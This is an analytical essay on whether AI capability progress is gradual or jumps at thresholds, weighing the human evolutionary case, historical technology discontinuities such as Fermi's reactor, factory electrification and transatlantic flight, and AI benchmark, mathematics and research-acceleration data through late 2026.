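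Byrnes accepted that the AI models of the time could often judge ideas too, but public models had no good way to make the results permanent. A model might correct a mistake during a conversation, but the correction would be lost when the conversation ended, whereas scientists remove a refuted idea from the next textbook. Letting models accumulate lasting results would be an abrupt change in mechanism. Performance could then grow quickly because the models already contained so much knowledge to build on, but the improvement would look more like a change in the rate of progress than an instant jump.

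How quickly such an AI system could make progress depends on whether it would need new experiments. Pope treats new data as a likely limit. Byrnes replies that some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement, and that published papers contain plenty of data that nobody has analysed well. Better judgement could therefore shorten the wait for new evidence, but not eliminate it where the necessary measurements do not exist.

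### How far the human jump should change anyone's mind

Christiano noted that there is a limit to how much the human case can reveal about intelligence. Let $s$ be the chance, judged before looking at humans, that evolution would produce such a jump for reasons of its own, even if intelligence has no thresholds. Then

$$\text{odds of thresholds after} \;\le\; \frac{1}{s}\times\text{odds of thresholds before}$$

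Someone who starts out 30 percent confident in thresholds can end up at most 46 percent confident if $s$ is one half, but up to 81 percent confident if $s$ is one tenth. Yudkowsky in effect argues that $s$ is small, since explanations that excuse a few awkward facts often turn out to be wrong. Pope puts $s$ close to 1, because he thinks the loss of learning at death made a jump almost inevitable once culture could accumulate. If Pope is right, the human case is little or no evidence for thresholds.

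The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would surely have taken that as a reason to expect smoother progress in AI, so its sudden development must be at least weak evidence for less smooth progress. Pope replied that a steady history is nearly impossible on any model of learning he finds credible, so nobody should draw lessons from its absence. Mowshowitz agreed that this would follow if the jump was so predictable, but said that most people would not have found it obvious beforehand.

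Mowshowitz also thought the bottleneck has a counterpart in AI. AI that improves the training of later AI resembles people working out how to teach the next generation, and AI that gathers training data resembles parents and teachers preparing lessons. Pope thought the resemblance was weak for research and moderate for data, and expected neither to release gains as suddenly as culture did. Mowshowitz answered that even if AI took over research one role at a time, the whole transition could take only years, compared with decades for the information age and centuries for industrial civilisation.

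Pope's near-certainty is hard to justify, because he knew the outcome when he explained it and the cause of the human jump is still disputed. But his explanation and Christiano's are both plausible enough to keep $s$ well above one tenth, so a modest increase in the odds of a threshold seems reasonable. That increase applies to jumps in ability. The human case doesn't particularly support a core that forms abruptly and stays hidden, because nobody has found an abrupt change in the human brain that came before the jump.

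## Thresholds and delays in the history of technology

In human evolution, nobody knows exactly when the mechanism changed, so it is hard to tell whether the effects came late. For inventions, both the date and the later performance are much better known.

### A reactor built one layer at a time

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) defines the multiplication factor, $k$, as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost in the generation before. If $k$ is below 1, each starting neutron leads to a total of $1/(1-k)$ neutrons, counting itself. The total is 10 when $k$ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. This is the same geometric series as for chains of ideas and copied skills. At $k = 1$ the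 sum has no limit, although neutrons split atoms in the same way as they do at lower values of $k$.

In late 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi's team tested this at the University of Chicago by stacking graphite bricks, many containing uranium, in a squash court under a stadium. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so each layer raised $k$. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the neutron activity at the pile's centre, which the team measured with indium foil. The last column is the square of the pile's effective radius, in centimetres, divided by that activity.

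| Layers | Neutron activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | No limit | – |

The activity rose by about 1,300 counts over the first 30 layers in the table and by 11,000 over the next nine. The last column fell steadily, and the team extended its curve to zero and estimated that the reaction would sustain itself at about the 56th layer. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi predicted the point almost to the brick, days in advance.

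The last column is a progress measure, like the ones Nanda and colleagues computed for grokking, but it also predicted when the jump would come. Fermi's team knew from theory which quantity would reach zero. They still needed measurements because, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the pile reached its critical size at three-quarters of the height called for by the most cautious estimates made before construction.

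With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium removed, $k$ was about 1.0006. At that value, the activity doubled only about once a minute, because fission releases a small share of its neutrons after a delay. On 2 December the team pulled out the last cadmium rod in steps. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each of the early steps, but kept rising after the final one. Fermi recalculated the rate of rise for several minutes before announcing that the reaction was self-sustaining.

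The team stopped the pile at half a watt and ran it at 200 watts ten days later. If activity doubles every minute, output rises from half a watt to 200 watts in less than nine minutes. Crossing the threshold had changed how the output grew, but for the first few minutes the output was unremarkable.

In this case, a gradual change in the underlying quantity had a sudden effect. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI able to build smarter AI could set off a similar feedback loop. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate events, so we would need a specific reason to expect this from AI. The comparison with fission doesn't give one, because nobody has measured an equivalent of $k$ for AI research.

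The atomic bomb is a less pure example of a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But a commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* thinks the physics of a chain reaction does not fully explain the suddenness, because learning to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity was also part of the progress. A chart of explosive power would have shown none of that work until 1945.

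### Electric motors in factories built for steam

The electric motor was a new mechanism whose effects took a long time to appear. The economist Paul David used this delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity much. He returned to the comparison in a longer essay, *Computer and Dynamo*, which treats both machines as "general purpose engines" that whole systems of production form around.

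As the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* recounts, Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, give figures from which one can work out how fast the motors spread through American factories:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower | Share of motor power using purchased electricity |
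|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Other estimates differ slightly. Devine (1983) puts the share in 1929 at about 78 percent, and Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, estimates that it rose from 10 to 80 percent between 1900 and 1930. By all of these estimates, motors took more than four decades after their first use in a factory to supply about four-fifths of factory power.

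A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned a shaft along the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The History News Network explains that factories therefore stacked their floors around the engine and that all belts ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor still had the same shafts, belts and building.

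*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes that swap as the first of three stages in the electrification of factories. In the second, owners divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. In the third, they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor. Electricity saved only a little energy, but it let owners reorganise the factory to get more output from the same capital and labour, which was its main benefit. For example, they no longer needed strong multi-storey buildings to keep heavy machines close to the engine, and could arrange the machines to suit the work.

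Productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes this to the new kind of factory. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing.

Slow adoption explains part of the delay. If a redesigned factory produces 30 percent more with the same inputs, and owners rebuild one factory in 30 each year, average productivity rises by about 1 percent of its starting level each year for three decades. The average rises gradually even though each factory's productivity jumps when its owner rebuilds it.

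But adoption cannot explain all of the speed-up. The motors' share of power rose by 50 percentage points in the 20 years before 1919 and by only 27 in the ten years after. If motors had brought their full benefit immediately, much of the speed-up should have come before the war. It came later, as one would expect if motors needed redesigned factories to bring that benefit. The timing is not conclusive, because other things changed after the war too.

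Someone who visited one of the few factories with a motor on every machine would have seen most of the productivity benefit years before it appeared in national statistics. Someone who counted motors instead would have expected the benefit too early, because the total included motors that still turned old shafts rather than individual machines.

### Computing power and the choice of curve

A new mechanism can also leave a long trend almost unchanged. Engineers have built computers from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips with billions of transistors, yet many charts of computing power per dollar show one rising line across all of them.

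The MOSFET, the type of transistor used in most chips today, dates from 1959. In data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2007, the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at practically the same rate before and after 1959. The first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors already in use, but engineers could keep making them smaller. This took decades of further work, and by the 1990s MOSFETs were about a twentieth the size of the older type.

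The invention therefore had little immediate effect, but it may have mattered a great deal to the trend. If the older transistors had stopped improving in the 1970s, for example, the trend would have flattened without a replacement. A new mechanism can prevent a slowdown, and a chart of the trend would not show that it had done so.

But Nordhaus also found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators, and progress was much faster afterwards. This break appears as a sharp bend in a chart that starts in 1900, but a chart that starts in 1950 leaves it out and looks like steady exponential growth.

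The main weakness of the claim that successive technologies form one smooth curve is that it depends on how the data are selected and fitted. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects to people who choose the time window and the measure to fit a narrative, and then find a pattern. Land speed records show that the choice of trend line also matters. AI Impacts finds no jump of more than ten years' progress if it fits one straight line to all the records, but four such jumps, of 12 to 25 years, if it fits several. With either fit, the rate of progress rose abruptly after the first jet-powered cars, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year.

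Whether progress looks discontinuous depends even more on the measure than on the curve. Grace gives the example of the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858 and took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. For a 140-character message, the cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in speed. But at that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

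A fairer test is to choose the measure first and extend the curve using only earlier data, as AI Impacts does at every point in a trend. In telecommunications, the product of how much a system can carry and how far it can carry it rose from 1840 to 2015 without ever jumping more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, despite several changes of technology. The total capacity of Atlantic cables also grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018, even though the cables changed from copper to optical fibre. Some long trends therefore stay smooth through abrupt changes of mechanism, but one has to check each trend.

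### Sixteen years from the first flight to the Atlantic

Powered flight began abruptly in 1903 but took years of improvement to become of much practical use. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour and flew only hundreds of feet. From then until 1976, airspeed records contain just one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, a 19-year jump by a British jet in 1956. Measured by airspeed, progress was gradual despite the abrupt invention, because the first plane was poor and engineers improved the design steadily.

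By contrast, the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped suddenly in 1919. Ocean liners had been getting faster for about 80 years, and planes had not affected the record because they could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. That year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it in a modified bomber in about 16 hours. Their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner, a jump that AI Impacts equates to roughly 350 years of progress at the earlier rate.

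Grace points out that the jump was so large because planes had been getting faster before they could compete with liners. Liners did not average 30 miles per hour until 1909, so if the Wrights' plane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of them. But planes did not have enough range to cross until their speed had improved greatly.

A missing complement caused this lag, as it did with electric motors, but the lag ended differently. Whether a delayed effect arrives gradually or all at once depends on whether part of the complement is useful. Owners could rebuild factories one at a time, so the benefit of electric motors spread slowly through the economy. But a plane with nine-tenths of the range needed to cross an ocean cannot make the crossing.

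Long-range missiles went through the same sequence in 1957. A missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, a speed that planes would have taken hundreds more years to reach on their trend at the time. The first missile with enough range therefore had to break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic by a huge margin. Earlier Atlantic records showed no sign of this jump, but Grace notes that someone who tracked rockets separately could have seen it coming, because rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds.

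### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for large jumps in many technologies to estimate how likely one is in AI. Its researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from other people, for which they offered a bounty. Their final list covered 21 areas of technology and 38 measures of progress. Twenty of the measures had at least one jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress, and 15 had one worth at least a hundred years.

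Many of these jumps came in noisy or patchy data, where a departure from the trend means little. The researchers judged that only ten events had clearly produced a jump of a century or more:

| Year | Event | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres |
| 1850s | *Great Eastern* | Ship size, to about five times the previous largest weight |
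| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message, previously over a week by ship |
| 1866 | Second Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude, from about 1 to 25 miles |
| 1919 | First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing, about fourfold |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of the longest span |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight |
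| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor, YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature for superconduction, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

Four of the ten involve speed across the Atlantic, where a new technology has to meet a minimum range before it counts at all.

Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32 percent, had at least one of these clear, large jumps. The researchers chose cases that they thought might contain jumps, so this is not a base rate for technology in general, and they describe their figures as a loose upper bound. One forecaster thought that 12 technologies on a less selective list of 50 had plausibly shown a big discontinuity, but this was a quick, subjective assessment that did not use measured trends.

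A technology is also much more likely to have a jump at some point in its history than in a particular decade. The measures averaged about 0.001 clear, large jumps per year, which would give roughly a 1 percent chance per decade. But some of the trends go back thousands of years with little data, which lowers the average, and most of the jumps of every size came after 1800. The true rate for a fast-moving modern technology could therefore be higher, despite the way the researchers chose their cases.

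On average, clear, large jumps accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in a trend. Grace was surprised by how common they were, having taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few.

The kind of measure made a large difference:

| Kind of measure | Number of measures | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
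| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Large jumps were mostly in qualities that were not the main point of the product. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun carried a small payload, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and seems to have been meant to frighten Parisians. People may have been able to build such a gun well before 1918 but had no reason to. This fits Christiano's expectation that progress is steadier in whatever people try hardest to improve, though six measures are too few to establish it.

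Some famous inventions produced no clear jump in performance. Syphilis deaths in the United States fell fastest shortly before penicillin could have been widely used. An earlier drug was already effective, and penicillin's main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant to take. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, but the jump at that time was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. Cases like these make it likely that many abrupt changes in mechanism never produce a jump in performance.

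A change in the rate of progress may be more basic than a jump. Fifteen of the 38 measures had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature for superconduction rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the new ceramic and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, further fast progress is likely after a jump.

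### New methods that start out worse

Christiano has argued that new methods usually start out worse than the old ones, even when they improve faster. Suppose an old method scores 100 and improves by 5 percent a year, while a new one scores 10 and improves by 50 percent a year. The new method overtakes the old one after about six and a half years. At that point, the growth rate of the best available score rises from 5 to 50 percent a year, but the score itself does not jump.

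He allowed for exceptions, though he thought they were uncommon. For example, if a project is useless until someone has paid an enormous fixed cost, there may be no poor early version, and the first version that works may be far better than what came before.

Critics replied that a weak start can make the later switch faster. While the new method is worse, it attracts little money or talent, so many easy improvements remain undiscovered. Once it pulls ahead, people move their resources to it. If this raised its growth in the example from 50 to 100 percent a year, its score would multiply by 8 in the three years after it overtook the old method, compared with 3.4 without the extra investment. The old method would improve by only 16 percent in that time.

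Christiano said that cars replaced horses slowly, after many bad cars. One critic answered that the bad cars had almost no effect on the horse business for a long time, so an investor in horses would still have been surprised. These accounts are compatible. People who watched cars had years of warning, as did people who watched rockets, but people who watched only the sales of horses and buggy whips had very little.

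Another critic thought that better algorithms were a counterexample, since a new one can make a task vastly faster as soon as someone thinks of it. Sorting is a standard example, because efficient methods are far faster than simple ones on long lists. But its history doesn't fit well, because people found a fairly good method early, which left less room for a later jump. The United States was already using an efficient method, radix sort, on its 1890 census cards. John von Neumann wrote down another, merge sort, in 1945, around the time that Konrad Zuse wrote down a slow one.

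The critic conceded that performance is much more continuous than ideas are, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas. How long this takes varies by idea. It took decades for the electric motor, which needed new buildings, but a new algorithm may need only a computer someone already owns.

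## What the record of AI progress up to 2026 shows

Some AI algorithms need far more computing power than anyone has when they first appear. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the transformer, introduced in 2017, kept extending its advantage over an older design for years as developers trained larger models.

### An advantage that grows with computing power

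By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues replaced features of a small transformer with older versions and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the newer features had each reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two.

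They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. For small models, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, together saved a factor of only 7.9.

The rest of the gain seems to depend on scale. When they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, transformers needed about an eighth of the computing power to reach a modest level of performance, but only 1/29 to reach a better one. They extrapolated these results to the computing power of 2023:

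| Change | Saving in computing power | Share of the total gain (on a log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The transformer's advantage grew without further inventions. By their estimates, the computing power behind notable models rose 4.1-fold a year, and the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM rose by about 63 percent a year. Together, these figures imply roughly

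$$f(C) \propto C^{0.35}$$

where $C$ is the computing power an LSTM would need and $f(C)$ is the factor by which a transformer reduces it. Ten times as much computing power makes the advantage 2.2 times as large.

This is an abrupt change in mechanism with a partly gradual effect, because the full effect required more computing power. But much of the effect came at once. At 2017 levels of computing power, the estimated saving was already 77-fold, equal to about four years of progress at the average rate implied by the 22,000-fold estimate. AI Impacts would not count a four-year jump as a discontinuity, and anyone who compared only small models would have seen a much smaller jump.

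An influential rule from 2020 for dividing computing power between model size and training text made models too large for the amount of text. The mistake had little effect on small models but mattered more as models grew, until a paper corrected it in 2022. By 2023 the correction was equivalent to about 15 months of progress at the average rate.

These figures rest on a very long extrapolation from tiny models and are sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with scale. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues still make a strong case that smooth algorithmic progress can be an artefact of the baseline, because one big invention followed by larger computers can look like steady invention. In their analysis, the newest transformers become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers,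 so their rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which training compute limits the benefit of better algorithms. In that case, a large improvement in algorithms would not have its full effect until training compute had increased enough to match.

### The faster trend since 2024

The next big change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such models had changed the trend on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two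 to three times as fast.

One of the three was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year without reasoning models and by 14 with them. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the trend line with them was 4.7 points above the line without them, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By mid-November 2026, the new line had reached 168, while the old one would have been at about 146. That gap equals more than three years of progress at the old rate, and most of it came from faster growth rather than the initial jump.

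The change may have been less abrupt than two straight lines suggest, because several smoothly accelerating curves predicted each individual measure about as well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. However, its method allowed for only one turning point, and Epoch AI has noted that real accelerations may be more continuous. Developers also made several changes in the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so the acceleration is hard to attribute to one mechanism.

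The acceleration also seems to have been uneven. The three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though a new core of general intelligence should have helped there too. But the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

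Whether a trend bends can depend on the scale. For its mathematics measure, Epoch AI assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. That is a reasonable convention, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that no known scale makes every unit of AI capability an equal amount of improvement. A different formula could stretch one part of the scale and turn a straight line into a bend, or a bend into a straight line.

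Time is an easier unit to interpret. The evaluation group METR measures how long tasks take people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months, but for more recent models it doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. In late 2026, a dashboard by Globaia gave a doubling time of four months. The speedup is again a change in the growth rate, and it was measured on programming tasks.

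Revenue has accelerated as well, partly because a faster-growing company has come to make up more of the total. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third. Aggregation usually hides sudden changes, but here it makes total growth speed up even though each company grows at a constant rate.

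### What the November 2026 record is worth

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 169 to 174. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain takes 4.3 months. The previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is not in the data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September, so the two models were probably released no more than ten weeks apart. Subtracting that gap from 4.3 months puts the new record about two to four months early.

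A longer comparison gives a slightly higher figure. The best score in the September data was 162.5, from June. The index then rose 11.5 points in five months, which would usually take ten, so the new record came about five months early. Extending the earlier trend gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent range of 164.5 to 174.1. The new score of 174 is near the top of that range.

Even this modest jump may partly reflect a change in the index itself. On 4 November, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, according to its *Our latest work*. Globaia now lists GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in the September data. If the new scale spreads models further apart, 5 points correspond to less than 4.3 months.

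### A backlog of open problems

Progress in mathematics looked very different. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tracked the 100 open problems that papers mention most often and found that 32 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025. At that earlier rate, resolving 32 would have taken at least 34 years, so the results came more than 33 years early. AI Impacts' definition classes that as a moderate discontinuity.

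One possible explanation is a threshold effect. In the formula above, a steady rise in ability multiplies the odds of solving a given problem by a constant factor. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and double every month, the chance of success is 6 percent after six months and 94 percent after 14. Problems of similar difficulty would become solvable at about the same time.

Famous open problems have accumulated over decades just beyond human ability, because people have already solved the problems they found easy. A solver that becomes slightly better than people, or good in a different way, can suddenly make progress on many of them. The Atlantic speed record was similar, because planes had been improving for years before they could compete for it.

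The history of AI in mathematics supports this explanation. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024 but solved extremely hard problems written for top experts by the end of 2025. Even the most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had a precursor. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that certain zeros of a function closely related to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians knew that these zeros were less than 1/2 away from the line. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that AI had reduced this distance to at most 3/8 before the full proof appeared on 20 November 2026.

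Few people took such results as a warning. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pointed out that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Their nine-year error is evidence about how well they forecast as much as about AI.

More effort explains part of the change, but not all of it. For the collection of results that OpenAI released in October 2026, a model tried about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Retraction Watch reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent. No group of mathematicians could have tried so many problems. Attention alone can also raise the number of solved problems. A website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős marked 111 as solved between January 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). People had solved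 some of these years earlier, but nobody had noticed.

But each solution cost little. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. That figure leaves out failed attempts on other problems, and a commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the problems it tried. Even at 1 percent, assuming equal spending on every problem, each solution would have cost about $20,000. Developers could easily have spent that much on 2024 models, but the spending would have made little difference if those models had almost no chance of success on any attempt. It became worthwhile once models had a reasonable chance.

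The third possibility, a new mechanism, is harder to judge because outsiders know little about how the developers trained these models, but there are some clues in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that two of OpenAI's solutions use his own favourite trick, which replaces a geometric object with one from another field. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and the two problems as different as could be. The model had applied a known method where nobody had thought to use it, which Sauer says is also how mathematicians usually work.

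Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the new results don't come mainly from skill at finding counterexamples. Steady improvement, a backlog of problems and the ease of making repeated attempts are enough to explain the jump, so it is only weak evidence of a new mechanism.

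### The dispute over acceleration

AI could also change the rate of progress by doing AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

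The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

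METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the 80 percent figure.

If they are right, the change inside the company was much larger than the change in its results. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must have helped researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms, which grow at a rate $g_A$, and more computing power, which grows at $g_C$. If total progress doubles while $g_C$ stays the same, algorithms must improve $m$ times as fast:

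$$2(g_A+g_C) = m\,g_A+g_C, \qquad m = 2+\frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

If computing power grows at 50% to 100% of the rate at which algorithms improve, $m$ is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must do so by the square of $m$, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. These numbers depend on a very simple model, but they show how a shortage of one input could turn a tenfold change in research work into a twofold change in progress.

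In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But The News International reported at the end of November that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

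We can compare both companies' accounts with the public scores that Epoch AI collected in September. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and then by 22 points a year until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast and close to METR's estimate. But Anthropic had not improved on the June score by mid-August, and including those two months lowers the ratio to 1.4. Google's best score rose by 17 points a year from May 2024 to November 2025 and then by only 5 or 6 points a year until August 2026, so its public models showed no speed-up either. All these rates depend on a few models with uncertain scores, and Google's most recent entry was from its cheaper Flash line.

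The two companies may therefore have had different experiences. Kavukcuoglu's remark could also fit a steady index if AI's help made up for slower progress elsewhere, much as smaller transistors kept computing power on its long trend. Without a figure for the factor's size, his remark is weak evidence of acceleration at Google.

### Did real novelty need a core?

In 2023, Ruthenis saw the lack of scientific breakthroughs as a sign that language models had no core of general intelligence. In *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong essay from March 2025, Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving AI would lead to general intelligence, and that the benefits of reinforcement learning would not extend far beyond fields where answers are easy to check. Ruthenis also doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, but granted that the other predictions might be wrong too if it did.

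The mathematical results of 2026 went well beyond what Ruthenis expected, although 68 of the 100 most-discussed problems are still open. The prediction about easily checked fields has held up better, because the acceleration Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Yudkowsky likewise expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything one can definitely test.

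By Ruthenis's own reasoning, breakthroughs must now count in favour of a core. Ruthenis allowed a 2 percent probability of a core for GPT-4. A result ten times as likely with a core as without one would raise that to 17 percent, and a result one hundred times as likely would raise it to 67 percent. The probability would hardly change if a large store of known methods and many attempts could produce the same proofs without a core.

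Ruthenis could reply that the 2025 essay distinguished proving conjectures from producing new ways of thinking, for which there is no easy test. Ruthenis made this distinction more than a year before the results, so it deserves to be taken seriously, even though it can sound like changing the standard after AI has met it. By contrast, in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who, within a week of the proof, said that AI still could not be creative because it had never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis.

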